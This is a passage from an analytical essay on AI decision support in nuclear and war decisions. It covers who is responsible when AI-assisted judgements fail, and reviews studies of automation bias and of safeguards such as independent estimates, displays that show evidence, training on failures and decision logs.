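*Computer says, “war”?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a collection of articles on AI in decisions to go to war. Erskine and Miller warn that leaders could remain formally in the loop while "merely endorsing computer-generated outputs" that they can neither understand nor audit. They present this as a risk and don't name a leader who has done it. Their contributors disagree about how such tools affect judgement. Neil Renic thinks that relying on them stops officials from developing the moral and political wisdom these decisions need. Karina Vold thinks the tools could improve officials' reasoning,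 for example by helping them picture a situation or by making up for fatigue. Both effects are plausible. An official may end up with better reasons by forming a view first and then asking the software for objections. Officials who start from the software's answer may never develop reasons of their own.

Strategic Command's more recent statements are consistent with either. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll told an intelligence conference that AI will not replace humans for key decisions and that its integration should preserve human judgement. He also wants the military to turn promising demonstrations into tools "a commander refuses to deploy without". Correll was talking about new technology in general, but a commander who will not act without a tool may find it hard to justify a decision against its advice.

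### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a machine contributes to harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. The term dates from 2004, when Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that the usual way of assigning blame no longer worked for machines that learn. Normally, the operator answers for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers if it does not. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can behave in ways that neither could predict. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting.

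In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the idea to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asked whether a court should try its programmers, the officer who sent it or the machine itself. He concluded that none of these would be satisfactory.

Both wrote mainly about machines that act by themselves. Adapted to an official who takes a machine's advice, the argument runs as follows:

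1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew the relevant facts.
2. An official who relies on an opaque system does not know why it gave its answer, and so cannot tell whether the answer is wrong.
3. The developers, the integrators and the staff who handled the output also lacked either control or knowledge.
4. A machine cannot be responsible.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible.

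Sparrow also argues that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe the enemy this minimum of respect, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who killed their family members and why. He accepts that nobody will be to blame for some accidents, but he considers it unethical to use a means of fighting that typically leaves nobody responsible.

### Whether ignorance is an excuse

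Requiring control and knowledge before blaming someone seems right in simple cases. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody would blame the technician.

Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it. A surgeon who operates without reading the patient's notes cannot plead that he didn't know about an allergy. Likewise, an official cannot plead that he didn't know how often a warning system was wrong if he never asked.

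Officials can also foresee that a system will make mistakes, even if they can't foresee which ones. Suppose tests show that a system gets one assessment in 1,000 wrong, and a command receives 5,000 assessments a year. The officer who approves the system should expect about five errors a year. Matthias stresses that errors are unavoidable in systems that learn by trial and error. That supports his view that no programmer caused the particular mistake, but it weakens his conclusion, because anyone who understands such a system and still puts it into service has accepted that it will make mistakes.

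Someone who thinks there is a responsibility gap could reply that this makes the officer responsible only for taking a risk. A health minister who approves a good vaccine with a very rare fatal side effect is not to blame for each death. This reply is fair, and it means that some harm from a well-chosen system may be nobody's fault. But it excuses only officials who had good grounds for accepting the risk, and those grounds would be hard to find because there is almost no record to test forecasts of nuclear war against.

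Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reject the requirement of control more directly. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous machine does. In a similar case from politics, Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, although an official inquiry later declined to blame the government.

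A president could agree in advance to answer for any decision made with AI advice. This would settle who had to answer, but it would not show that the president deserved the blame. It might also make the people who build and test the system less careful, because they would know that someone else had already agreed to answer for their mistakes.

### Advisers whom leaders cannot check

Leaders have always relied on advisers whose work they could not check. No president can retrace a veteran intelligence analyst's reasoning or interview a spy's sources. If this excused leaders, hardly any would ever have been responsible for a war. Yet few people think that the flawed intelligence on Iraq's weapons relieved George W. Bush and Tony Blair of responsibility for the 2003 invasion.

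A human adviser who misleads a president can share the blame, because investigators can question her under oath and the president can dismiss her. Software cannot be held accountable in these ways, so the blame an adviser would have shared must fall on whoever chose, tested or approved the system, or no one will bear it.

People can judge the choice to rely on a system as they would any other act. Matthias mentions this only in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, but calls it "a different point". For nuclear decisions it may be the main point, because a government has years to choose a warning system and find out how it fails, while the official who receives an alarm has only minutes to act and probably little chance to understand it.

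Another answer is to have people check the machine. Matthias considers this for a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He objects that if an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. His objection holds for a clinic with no pathologist, but checking often takes much less work than doing the whole task. If software searches 10,000 satellite images and picks out 30, an analyst can look at those 30, though she will not find what the software missed. A forecast of an adversary's intentions is harder to check because the events it predicts have not happened yet.

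Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that people can use an opaque system responsibly if they have good judgement and a minimum of knowledge about what it does. In their example, software wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and takes no action, and does not need to know why the software made the mistake.

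However, the guard did need the video. A warning officer who can see the satellite and radar data separately is in a similar position, unlike a president who hears a forecast over the telephone. Wood and Rebera also rely on judgement developed through experience, and no living leader has experience of deciding whether to fight a nuclear war. Their argument therefore applies much better to warning crews than to presidents. They also acknowledge that using an unpredictable system may be negligent if the user can foresee a dangerous result, which is another reason to blame an official for relying on a system he did not understand.

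### The people behind the system, and the machine itself

Sparrow thinks that the more autonomous a machine is, the less responsible its programmers and commanders are for what it does, but by "autonomous" he means acting on something like its own beliefs and values. He says that "fire and forget" weapons, which find their own way to a target, raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. By that standard, a classifier that picks out missile plumes does not relieve anyone of responsibility. It is less clear whether a language model that drafts strike options does, because its developers cannot predict what it will write but can still test it and restrict its use.

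Developers, integrators and staff rarely have full control or knowledge, but most have some. If an integrator like those Müller and colleagues describe finds that a model misidentifies sunlight as missiles and doesn't report it, she is responsible for that failure to report. If she reports it and a general overrules her, the general takes on most of the responsibility.

Erskine and Miller warn that because language models imitate deliberation so well, leaders may come to regard them as agents that can bear responsibility, and so let themselves "off the moral hook". Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, finds Sparrow's argument inconsistent because it treats the machine as making real decisions but not as responsible for them. If the machine really makes the decisions, it should answer for them; otherwise, the people who built and used it should.

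Sparrow thinks that weapons of mass destruction already violate his condition, because when someone uses them, nobody takes responsibility for deciding which people die. If he is right, using nuclear weapons was unethical on these grounds before AI, and AI advice makes it only somewhat worse. His claim is open to doubt, since a president who orders a strike on a city knows that he is choosing to kill the people in it. Anyone who thinks the president could answer for those deaths still has to decide whether he could do so if he had chosen the target on a model's advice.

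The argument shows that responsibility for a decision made with AI advice can move from the person who acts on the advice to people who made choices earlier. It also shows that a small amount of harm may remain for which nobody deserves blame, but it does not establish that nobody is responsible for the decision. A state may still owe compensation for the remaining harm, because legal liability does not always require individual fault.

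### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to say who is morally responsible for the result. Many people had some control or knowledge in such cases, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody had enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out who was responsible for a failure.

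Responsibility for American missile warning was split between two commands before anyone added modern AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee pointed out to Correll that Strategic Command is responsible for the integrity of the warning and attack assessment system. But Space Command has taken over the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that combines the sensor data. The committee asked how he would keep this split from harming the mission, and Correll promised close cooperation, certification and end-to-end testing. If AI in the combining software reported a missile that did not exist, Space Command could say that Strategic Command had vouched for the whole system. Strategic Command could reply that it did not run the software, and both could blame the contractor.

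The Pentagon has tried to reduce this confusion by putting the head of Strategic Command in charge of the whole NC3 enterprise, including its requirements and engineering standards. If he disagrees with the Air Force or the Navy about a system, he can take the dispute to a senior council and ultimately to the deputy defence secretary. But the armed services and several defence agencies still provide the equipment, and an under secretary oversees purchasing.

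Intelligence work involves even more people. Erskine and Miller note that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them protective of their independence, and expect them to develop their own AI systems. A president could then receive several conflicting machine assessments, or one compromise between them. The compromise may be worse for accountability, since it might not match any one organisation's reasoning, so nobody could fully defend it.

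Thompson rejected the easy solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole. He preferred to look at what each official contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. This takes more work, but it avoids treating responsibility as a fixed amount to divide up. For example, if two officers could each have stopped a false report alone, both may be fully to blame.

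### Blame on the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the human operator closest to the accident, even if that person had little control. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447 after its autopilot shut off.

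Petrov seems to have received this treatment even though he was right. By his own account, his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his logbook during the alarm. He thought that if they had rewarded him, the people responsible for the faulty satellites would have had to answer for them.

A pledge to keep a human in the loop can make this worse. It ensures that someone is always formally responsible for the decision, but not that this person could have prevented the mistake. A government might also find it easier to conclude that its officer supervised the system badly than to admit that the system was faulty.

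Sometimes, though, the nearest human really is at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone for much of the trip, and they also criticised Uber's poor safety culture. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The case resembles the pattern Elish describes, except that the driver was also at fault.

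### One false warning and three explanations

Suppose Major Hale, a warning officer, is on duty when software that combines satellite data reports four missiles with 94 per cent confidence. Her screen does not show the underlying measurements. Her orders are to report within 60 seconds and to pass on any warning above 90 per cent confidence. She tells her commander that she has high confidence in an attack. Bombers take off, and one crashes, killing its crew. A few minutes later, radars find no missiles.

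Investigators find that sunlight on clouds caused the alarm. The developer had updated the software three weeks earlier. An integrator had tested the update and reported that it tripled false alarms around dawn. A colonel facing a deadline approved the update anyway, and nobody told the crews.

| Explanation | What it would mean here | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Nobody could have known, so nobody is to blame | Poorly, because the integrator's tests had revealed this kind of error |
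| Many hands | The developer, the colonel, whoever should have told the crews and the authors of the 90 per cent rule all contributed | Well, though they are not equally to blame |
| Blame on the nearest human | The Air Force punishes Hale because she made the report | Well, if that is how the investigation ends |

The colonel deserves the most blame, because he knew about the danger and could have prevented it. The integrator did her job. Hale had almost no control, since she obeyed an order that looked reasonable and could not see the evidence. Her one mistake was presenting the software's confidence as her own. She could have taken a few seconds to say, "The software reports four missiles at 94 per cent, and I can't confirm it," which would have told her commander much more.

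Small changes to the story would change the verdict. If thorough tests had found no problem with the update, the case would come close to a real responsibility gap, although the command would still have to justify using software it knew would sometimes fail. If Hale's screen had shown that all four reports came from one satellite facing the sun, and she had ignored this, she would deserve much of the blame. Investigators would need the test results, the colonel's signed approval and a copy of what was on Hale's screen to tell these versions apart, because without those records they would know for certain only that Hale made the call.

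### Accountability before the event

Investigators can study Hale's case because almost everyone survived. After a nuclear exchange there might be no court to try anyone, no legislature to demand an explanation, and no archive. Even if some institutions survived, the threat of a trial probably wouldn't make a leader much more careful, since he would already be risking his own life and his country.

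People could still be held accountable after a conventional war, and perhaps after a very limited nuclear one. Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war reported in 2016, 13 years after the invasion, and relied heavily on government documents. Sarah Logan, whose work Erskine and Miller summarise, observes that governments normally produce such records when they consider going to war. She worries that AI will replace some of this documented discussion with outputs that nobody can explain. She proposes borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law, so that investigators can assign accountability without complete records or certainty about what happened inside the AI system. This may be a good solution, but only if courts still exist.

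Another contributor, Ashley Deeks, asks how much care a state must have taken to avoid responsibility under international law if its autonomous system starts a war by mistake. Her question is useful even if no court ever hears the case, because the state has to take this care in advance, when it tests and approves the system. Officials can also be questioned about those decisions at that stage, whereas after a nuclear war there may be no one left to question them.

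#### Approval

A named official could approve each AI system before it contributes to nuclear warnings or plans. The official would state in the approval what the system may do, how often it failed in tests, and which conditions the tests did not cover. The official would then have to defend the approval to people outside the programme.

By law, Strategic Command already assesses the safety, reliability, performance and military effectiveness of American nuclear weapons every year. Correll told the Senate that this has been an effective way of finding problems. Congress could require an equivalent report on AI. But because a developer can change a model overnight, much faster than a warhead ages, an official's approval of a model should lapse whenever the developer changes it. Under that rule, Hale's colonel would at least have had to sign for the update by name.

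If the official could not refuse to sign, the government would only have chosen in advance whom to blame. Requiring signatures from a dozen offices would bring back the problem of many hands, since each office could assume that another had checked the difficult parts.

Someone with power over the programme must also examine the approval. In the United States this could be Congress, which authorises, funds and oversees the modernisation of nuclear forces and NC3 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2025). A committee could hear the evidence in secret and withhold money from a system that its sponsors could not explain. Few legislators know much about AI, so they would need technical staff with security clearances. China and North Korea have no independent legislature that could play this role, and reviewers there would most likely answer to the same leadership that wanted the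 system.

Osonde Osoba, also in Erskine and Miller's collection, proposes a minimum standard for governing AI in military organisations, which he hopes will create a culture of accountability within them. An internal standard could work in countries where outside scrutiny is impossible, but it would probably be weaker than such scrutiny because officers would be judging their own superiors' projects.

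#### Records

A useful record would include the inputs and outputs that integrators would log, the software version, what the official saw and the reasons the official gave. Most of this can be recorded automatically, so it need not take any of the few minutes the president has to decide. A government could keep copies far from likely targets, although it could not count on anyone reading them after a large war.

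The records are more likely to be useful in peacetime. If the software logs every assessment, reviewers can see whether officers ever disagree with it. Suppose a crew has accepted all of the last 2,000 assessments, and later checks show that 40 were wrong. The command would then know, without waiting for an accident, that its human check was not working, and senior officers would have to explain why they had kept relying on it.

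Records also make it harder to invent reasons afterwards. An official who followed a model's recommendation might come to believe he had reached the same view on his own. A log showing that he gave no reason until the model supplied one would cast doubt on that belief, but it could not prove what he had been thinking.

#### Review

False alarms give outsiders a chance to ask questions they might not be able to ask after a war. After the false alarms of June 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the American warning system and reported to the Senate Armed Services Committee that October. If AI contributes to a future false alarm, a similar investigation could examine both the software and the decision to adopt it.

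Exercises can test whether officials still have their own reasons for what they recommend. After a simulated crisis, reviewers could ask a commander to defend his recommendation without citing the software's conclusion. If he could not, they would have found a serious weakness. Shanahan proposes studies of AI's influence on nuclear decisions, with support from experts at technology companies and universities. Outsiders would be useful in the exercises too, because they might be more willing to tell a general that his explanation is unsound.

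None of this would hold the president to account for the order itself. Approval and review can establish whether the government was right to rely on a system, but the president can still misuse good advice. Some members of Congress have proposed forbidding a president to use nuclear weapons first without a declaration of war. He would then have to give his reasons for a first strike to people who could refuse him. The requirement would not apply to a launch on warning, where a false AI assessment could do the most damage. When the Senate committee asked Correll whether the president should remain the sole authority for using nuclear weapons, he said yes.

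## Training, displays and staff procedures that protect judgement

Officers can use an AI system badly even when their government approved it carefully. Researchers have tried many ways of helping people judge a machine's advice, from training them on its failures to hiding its answer until they have formed their own. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, students and online volunteers. Of the experiments in this section, only Tao's involved a nuclear crisis, and none tested serving warning officers.

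### People and AI together

A person and an AI working together usually do worse than the better of the two would do alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they scored 0.23 standard deviations below the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The same researchers' update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), uses AI agents to find and read new experiments on generative AI. It covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis, and finds a gap of 0.35 standard deviations in the experiments that also tested the AI alone. With a gap of that size, if results follow a bell curve, the better performer alone would beat the combination about 60 per cent of the time.

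The average hides large differences between tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI had the same accuracy on two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Across the 2024 experiments, combining people with AI improved performance on tasks where people alone did better than the AI, and reduced it where the AI alone did better. One suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

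Software is probably better than officers at picking a missile plume out of cluttered infrared data, so an officer who second-guesses every detection may add more errors than she removes. But she may have information that the software lacks, such as Norway's announcement of a rocket launch. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did.

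Both findings support dividing the work, so that software searches the data and officers compare its results with other sensors and the political situation. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this does not prove the division caused the improvement.

To find out whether human checking of the software helps, a command has to test the crew alone, the software alone and the two together. It should also count false alarms and missed attacks separately, because a single accuracy score gives both errors equal weight.

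### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An officer could record her own estimate before the screen shows the software's. This would keep her from anchoring on the software's answer and give her commander an opinion independent of it. This step takes as long as one unaided assessment.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which members of the public read witness statements in mock criminal cases. In the first, with 150 people, a supposed AI judged two cases correctly and the third wrongly. Participants who gave a verdict before seeing the wrong advice were more accurate than those who saw the advice first.

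This shows that bad advice damages the judgements that follow it. A study of six breast radiologists suggests that people also often abandon a correct judgement when a machine contradicts them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that researchers secretly altered 30 per cent of an AI's ratings of 200 mammograms. The radiologists followed the altered advice 36 per cent of the time when they saw it first, and switched to it 34 per cent of the time when they saw it after their own reading.

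Hiding good advice until people have made their own judgement can also lead to worse decisions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial in which 70 doctors worked on difficult cases. Doctors scored 85 per cent when they consulted the AI first, 82 per cent when they answered before consulting it, and 75 per cent without AI. The difference between the first two scores was not significant, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

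In another procedure, people never see the AI's answer. One person and the AI judge separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Beyond AI advice* by recombining more than 41,000 past decisions on matters such as skin cancer and deepfakes. The procedure beat the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises a person, by 4.45 percentage points. The second person was needed in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

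The AI in those tests was right 77 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the tie-breaking procedure did about 12 points worse than the usual arrangement, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. By Berger and colleagues' figures, the procedure loses its advantage once the AI is wrong in more than about 47 per cent of cases. In calm times, about 99 in 100 alarms from the hypothetical satellite system would be false, so a rule that improved the crew's average accuracy could make the crew worse at handling alarms.

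The flaw is letting the majority decide. Judgements can still be kept separate if two officers make independent estimates and the commander hears both, along with the software's, without treating them as votes.

### Showing evidence and doubt

A display could show what each sensor has detected, what it has failed to detect and how uncertain the software is, instead of giving a verdict. A confidence score alone does not seem to help much, since showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues wrongly treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent. A warning officer would make the same mistake if she counted the software's 94 per cent and her own reading of the same satellite image as two independent pieces of evidence. The display should therefore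 show which data each assessment used.

AI advice can also make people less willing to admit doubt. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers by 30 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 17 points. Giving people a stake in being right reduced the loss of accuracy to about 11 points but did not make them significantly more willing to admit ignorance.

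A warning console could include a "cannot tell" button that is as easy to press as the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's errors less often when doing so took extra effort. If officers can accept a warning with one click but have to type a paragraph to reject it, they will accept more warnings, whatever the evidence.

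More detail takes longer to read. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that showing an AI's intermediate steps could help people on hard tasks when the AI's advice was misleading, but that the extra mental load might cancel the benefit. None of these display experiments took place in a warning centre, so designers would have to test each layout on crews working under time pressure.

### Explanations

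Software can also display reasons for its conclusion, for example by highlighting the part of an image that influenced it most. In theory, a person who sees a bad reason will reject the conclusion.

The radiologists in the mammogram study seemed to do this. When the software added heat maps, they followed wrong advice about half as often, in 18 per cent of cases when the advice came first and 17 per cent when it came second. However, they always used the heat maps in the last of three sessions on the same mammograms, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

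Other medical studies are less encouraging. The Radiological Society of North America describes one in which physicians who received wrong AI advice were right only 23.6 per cent of the time when it came with case-specific explanations, and 26.1 per cent with more general ones. The specific explanations made physicians trust the AI faster whether or not it was right. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* covers a study in which a biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them.

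In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations. In 2026, they found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but again they could not show that the explanations were the cause.

These results may differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the whole task. An officer can quickly check the statement "all four reports come from one satellite, which is facing the sun", but not three fluent paragraphs on why an adversary will back down, which may only make the forecast more convincing. During an emergency, warning software should probably give only explanations that officers can check quickly.

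### Someone to argue against the AI

A command could assign one officer to look for reasons the AI might be wrong. This makes dissent part of somebody's job, so a junior officer does not have to volunteer it in front of a general.

The nearest evidence comes from studies in which people questioned the AI's advice themselves, rather than having a colleague do it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which users who had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong relied on bad advice less than users who simply received explanations. However, the most effective versions of this exercise were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. The experiments did not involve military staff.

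An officer assigned to object to every alarm will soon be easy to ignore, and one who argues too well might talk colleagues out of believing a real attack. The officer might avoid both problems by only naming one observation that would differ if the alarm were false and saying whether anyone has checked it. In the false alarm of November 1979, that observation was the direct data from the satellites and radars.

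Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a finite resource. A crew cannot argue over thousands of routine detections, so it should save such debate for warnings that are about to go to senior officials.

### Training on failures

Crews can see the software make mistakes in a simulator before they encounter one on duty. In Tao's experiment, people who had seen the AI fail were much less likely to follow its false warning of a North Korean attack.

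An older experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), shows why the kind of failure matters. Engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that detected faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail, but only half saw it miss faults during training. In the test, the aid missed two faults and later gave a wrong diagnosis.

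| Error | Saw the aid miss faults in training | Only received a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The analysis included only 23 students, but the first difference is large. The second group learned almost as much from one missed fault during the test as the first group had learned from the training. Yet neither group learned to distrust the diagnoses, which had always been correct until then. In an earlier study by the same laboratory, training with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch for missed faults.

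A warning crew should practise with missed launches, false alarms, wrong identifications and faults that affect two sensors at once. The exercises should also include correct warnings, or the crew may learn to reject whatever the software reports.

Training sharply reduced one kind of error in Bahner's experiment, but it does not eliminate automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concludes that the bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Professional experience also reduces the bias without eliminating it. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists received suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the inexperienced, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the very experienced.

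Training takes staff time, but it happens before a crisis and so doesn't reduce the time available for decisions during one. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita recommend qualification standards for users and regular reviews of policy as the technology changes. Crews should probably requalify after any update that changes how the software fails, since training on the old version's errors may not prepare them for new ones.

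### Practice without AI

People may lose skills when software does the work for them, so crews could regularly assess events with the AI switched off. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes a study in which students who used generative AI did better during practice than students who never had it, but 17 per cent worse on the exam, which they took without AI.

Those students were learning a subject for the first time, so the result is stronger evidence of a risk to new officers who train with AI from their first day than to veterans who learned to read sensor data years earlier. It also does not show how much practice is enough.

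A second crew can practise by assessing the same events without AI while the first crew does the actual work. This is safer than switching off the AI on a live shift, which might let a real error through. If 1,500 events a year needed some assessment, giving one in ten to an unaided crew would provide about three practice cases a week. The sessions would also provide data on how well people perform without AI, which a command needs to judge whether its human check is working.

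### Keeping AI systems from feeding one another

If one AI sees another's conclusion before reaching its own, its agreement adds little evidence that the conclusion is correct. Software engineers could withhold the first system's output until the second has saved its own, and give each system different sensor data where possible.

Telling the second system to think independently may not be enough. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was told to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. The doctors thought they were getting a second opinion, but the AI often repeated their answers when these were already in the conversation. Its answers overlapped completely with the doctor's in 48 per cent of those cases, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first.

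*Trusting the Tool* studies how a language model uses another program's findings when searching code for security flaws. It tests remedies borrowed from research on people, including labels showing where each finding came from and a requirement that the model commit to an answer first. No comparable test on military warning software is public.

Keeping the systems separate need not delay a warning if they run in parallel. It requires more computing power, and it reduces accuracy somewhat unless a merged assessment runs as well.

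### Logs of who relied on what

Automatic logs can show whether officers check the software's evidence. In Bahner's experiment, the students had to click to see each reading, so the researchers knew which ones they had checked. Those who caught the wrong diagnosis had earlier looked at an average of 89 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed it. A commander could use similar logs to spot crews that have stopped checking, before they miss anything important.

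But a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at everything they needed to refute it. A log showing that a reading was on the screen therefore doesn't prove that anyone understood it.

Comparing decisions with outcomes can also reveal possible over-reliance on a system. Agudo and colleagues cite a system that prison officials in Catalonia use to predict which inmates will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the inmates it rated as high risk went on to reoffend. The low rate of disagreement gives reviewers a reason to check whether officials deferred blindly, but it does not prove that they did, because the system may have been right about the many inmates it rated as low risk.

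Logs could also make officers more deferential to the AI. As Amoroso and colleagues point out, someone who overrides a system may take the blame if the override goes wrong, while someone who follows bad advice can blame the AI. Reviewers should therefore examine cases where officers wrongly accepted advice as strictly as cases where they wrongly rejected it. A detailed record of how officers respond to alarms would be valuable to an adversary, so it needs strong protection. None of the studies above tested whether logging improves military decisions.

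### The European Leadership Network's simulation

The European Leadership Network (ELN), a group of current and former European leaders, has tried combining several of these ideas in a nuclear setting. In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, Pogrebna and Paul (2026) describe a workshop whose participants included former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Working in groups, they used a prototype "digital twin", a computer model of a real system, to simulate the setting in which leaders would make decisions during a nuclear crisis. Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues (2025) had proposed such tools in an earlier ELN brief, *Technological complexity and risk reduction*.

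Each group went through the same crisis three times. In the first round, participants had only diplomatic options, intelligence updates and their own discussion. The second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept these and also gave the group AI-based warnings before it discussed its choice. The warnings marked points where bias might enter but recommended no action.

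Participants tended to trust the AI when it agreed with them. One said, "It confirmed what we were already thinking". When it contradicted them, they were more likely to set its output aside than to investigate it, and few groups described stopping to ask what the model assumed or how they would detect an error. Participants also thought that anyone who objected after a group had reached a provisional consensus would face social consequences, which supports giving a named person the job of objecting.

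The workshop did not show whether the warnings worked. Pogrebna and Paul do not report a measured effect or the number of participants, and much of their evidence is participants' views on how real leaders might behave. Every group also received the warnings on its third attempt at the same crisis, when it already knew the story. A stronger test would give the warnings to a random half of the groups on their first attempt. It should also include some misplaced warnings, because people may also place too much trust in an AI that warns them about bias.

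### An illustrative ten-minute warning

Time pressure makes these protections more necessary and harder to use. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and later with AI. About 7 per cent of the time, wrong AI advice led the experts to change a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the errors larger and increased the experts' reliance on the AI.

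All times in the timeline below are invented for illustration. In this scenario, missiles appear to be coming from a submarine, coastal radars could detect them within three minutes, and the president has ten minutes to send an order before they arrive.

| Clock | What happens | Protective measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Satellites report four missiles, and software begins its analysis | Logging starts automatically |
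| 0:00–0:45 | Two officers separately examine the satellite data and record their estimates | The screen hides the software's verdict |
| 0:45–1:30 | The officers see the software's estimate of 94 per cent and report all three estimates to their commander | The display keeps satellite and radar data separate |
| 1:30–3:30 | The commander opens a conference call and aides find the president | A third officer looks for the best reason to doubt the alarm |
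| 3:00 | Radars should by now have detected any real missiles | The radar data bypass the software |
| 3:30–5:30 | The president hears the warning, the radar result and the options | The third officer speaks for 30 seconds |
| 5:30–9:00 | The president asks questions and decides | Advisers state that waiting is an option |
| 9:00–10:00 | If the president orders a launch, the command centre checks his identity and sends the order | |

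The officers' first estimates take 45 seconds and the third officer's objection takes 30. Together they cut the president's time for questions and deliberation from four minutes and 45 seconds to three and a half minutes, a serious loss of about a quarter. The estimates are easier to justify because they give the commander two opinions that the software could not have influenced. None of these studies tested the measure behind the objection in a group, so the third officer should skip it if there is nothing specific to say.

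The radar result may matter more than either, because no staff procedure changes the estimated chance of a real attack as much. In the earlier worked example, that chance falls to about 0.01 per cent if independent radars detect nothing at three minutes in calm times.

A president deciding whether to launch on warning would not have time for several useful steps. The doctors in Everett's trial spent more than ten minutes on an average case, so a president could not hold the same kind of discussion with an AI. Staff could not trace a doubtful intelligence report to its source, read a long explanation of a forecast or commission a new analysis from another model. Some of these steps would become possible if the president chose to wait for confirmation before launching.

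The rest of the work has to be finished before the alarm:

- Crews have trained on false alarms, missed launches and correct warnings, and have practised without AI.
- Engineers have separated the systems' data and tested the display on tired people in a hurry.
- The command has measured how well crews and software perform alone and together.
- Everyone on the call knows who will raise objections and for how long.

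Exercises could replace the invented times with measured ones. If most officers need two minutes to form their own estimate, the command would have to shorten the task, start the conference call before they finish, or accept that they will see the software's output before forming their own estimate.

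## Which nuclear tasks AI should be kept out of

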